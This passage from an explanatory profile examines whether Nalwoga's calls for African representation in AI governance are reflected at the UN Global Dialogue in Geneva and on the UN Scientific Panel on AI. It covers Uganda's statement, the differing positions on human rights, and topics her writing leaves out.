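Nalwoga named events that people could use to judge whether the world was taking African priorities into account. Two of them have now happened: the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report.

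The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. It is open to all UN member states, unlike the G7 or the G20, and other groups can also take part. Delegations from 163 countries attended, including more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. At most about 30 UN members were absent, so at least two dozen African governments must have attended, and probably many more.

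Uganda was one of them. Alioni Yorke Odria, a junior minister, gave the country's statement on behalf of President Museveni, according to the Ministry of ICT's *Uganda Champions Inclusive Global AI Governance at UN Dialogue*. Odria told the meeting that Uganda had not come to receive guidelines from others: "We come to help write them." He said Africa has less than 1% of the world's AI computing capacity and asked for more computing resources, training and investment. He also wanted standards that would let other countries recognise and use technology built in Uganda.

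The statement is close to Nalwoga's argument about representation, though there is no sign that her article influenced it. But a government does not necessarily speak for its citizens. Odria called for transparency, accountability and human oversight to protect people's rights. His delegation included the head of the communications regulator, which had ordered the election shutdown six months earlier. The ministry's account of the delegation mentions no civil society group.

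Countries at the meeting did not share a position on human rights. The statement by the Group of 77 and China, a negotiating bloc that includes most African states, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). The EU, Australia and Uruguay all referred to human rights law. Most countries wanted universal access to AI and the ability to govern it.

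Two of Nalwoga's goals may conflict. She wants common positions and policy that respects rights, but a large bloc may reach agreement by leaving out what its members dispute, which may well include rights. An African position could avoid this if governments chose to build it on the ethical parts of the African Union's strategy and civil society groups had enough access to press them. After the Dialogue, the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* asked states to develop human rights expertise as well as technical skills, and to include civil society in the work.

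African representation is more encouraging on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, where at least six of the 40 members come from African states, including Joyce Nakatumba Nabende of Uganda, according to the panel's membership list (2026). Six would be 15% of the panel, well below the 28% of UN member states that are African. They serve as individual experts and do not speak for their governments. Three panel members lead AI laboratories at public universities in sub-Saharan Africa, according to IDRC, Canada's international development research agency.

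In a preliminary report published on 1 July, the panel warned that countries will not share the benefits of AI fairly unless governments invest in infrastructure, skills, governance and international cooperation, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*. Nalwoga describes largely the same priorities. Uganda welcomed the report but encouraged the panel to draw more on research and experience from the Global South. The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027.

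### What she has not addressed

CIPESA's work on AI covers much more than Nalwoga's article. CIPESA lists research on data protection, disinformation, digital trade and algorithmic accountability, and its 2025 report on internet freedom in Africa dealt with AI's effects on democracy. According to an article by Raylenne Kambua that appears with CIPESA's *Zimbabwe's National AI Strategy*, CIPESA's study of Kenya found that AI gives citizens new abilities but also makes surveillance and manipulation easier. Nalwoga does not repeat these findings in her article, and her part in the research is not known.

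In her own published statements on AI, Nalwoga discusses who takes part in making the rules, whether officials have the skills to make them well, and, in general terms, the protection of rights. She calls for "progressive AI policies" but does not specify what they should require of companies or ministries. She does not discuss whether governments should license AI developers, how they should limit surveillance, or who should pay when an AI system causes harm.

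She also appears to have published nothing on whether people might lose control of highly capable AI systems. Research ICT Africa criticises global safety discussions for concentrating on the most advanced models while ignoring present harms such as targeted hate and damage to elections. Nalwoga may agree, but she does not say so, and a short article about one summit does not show her opinion on subjects it leaves out.
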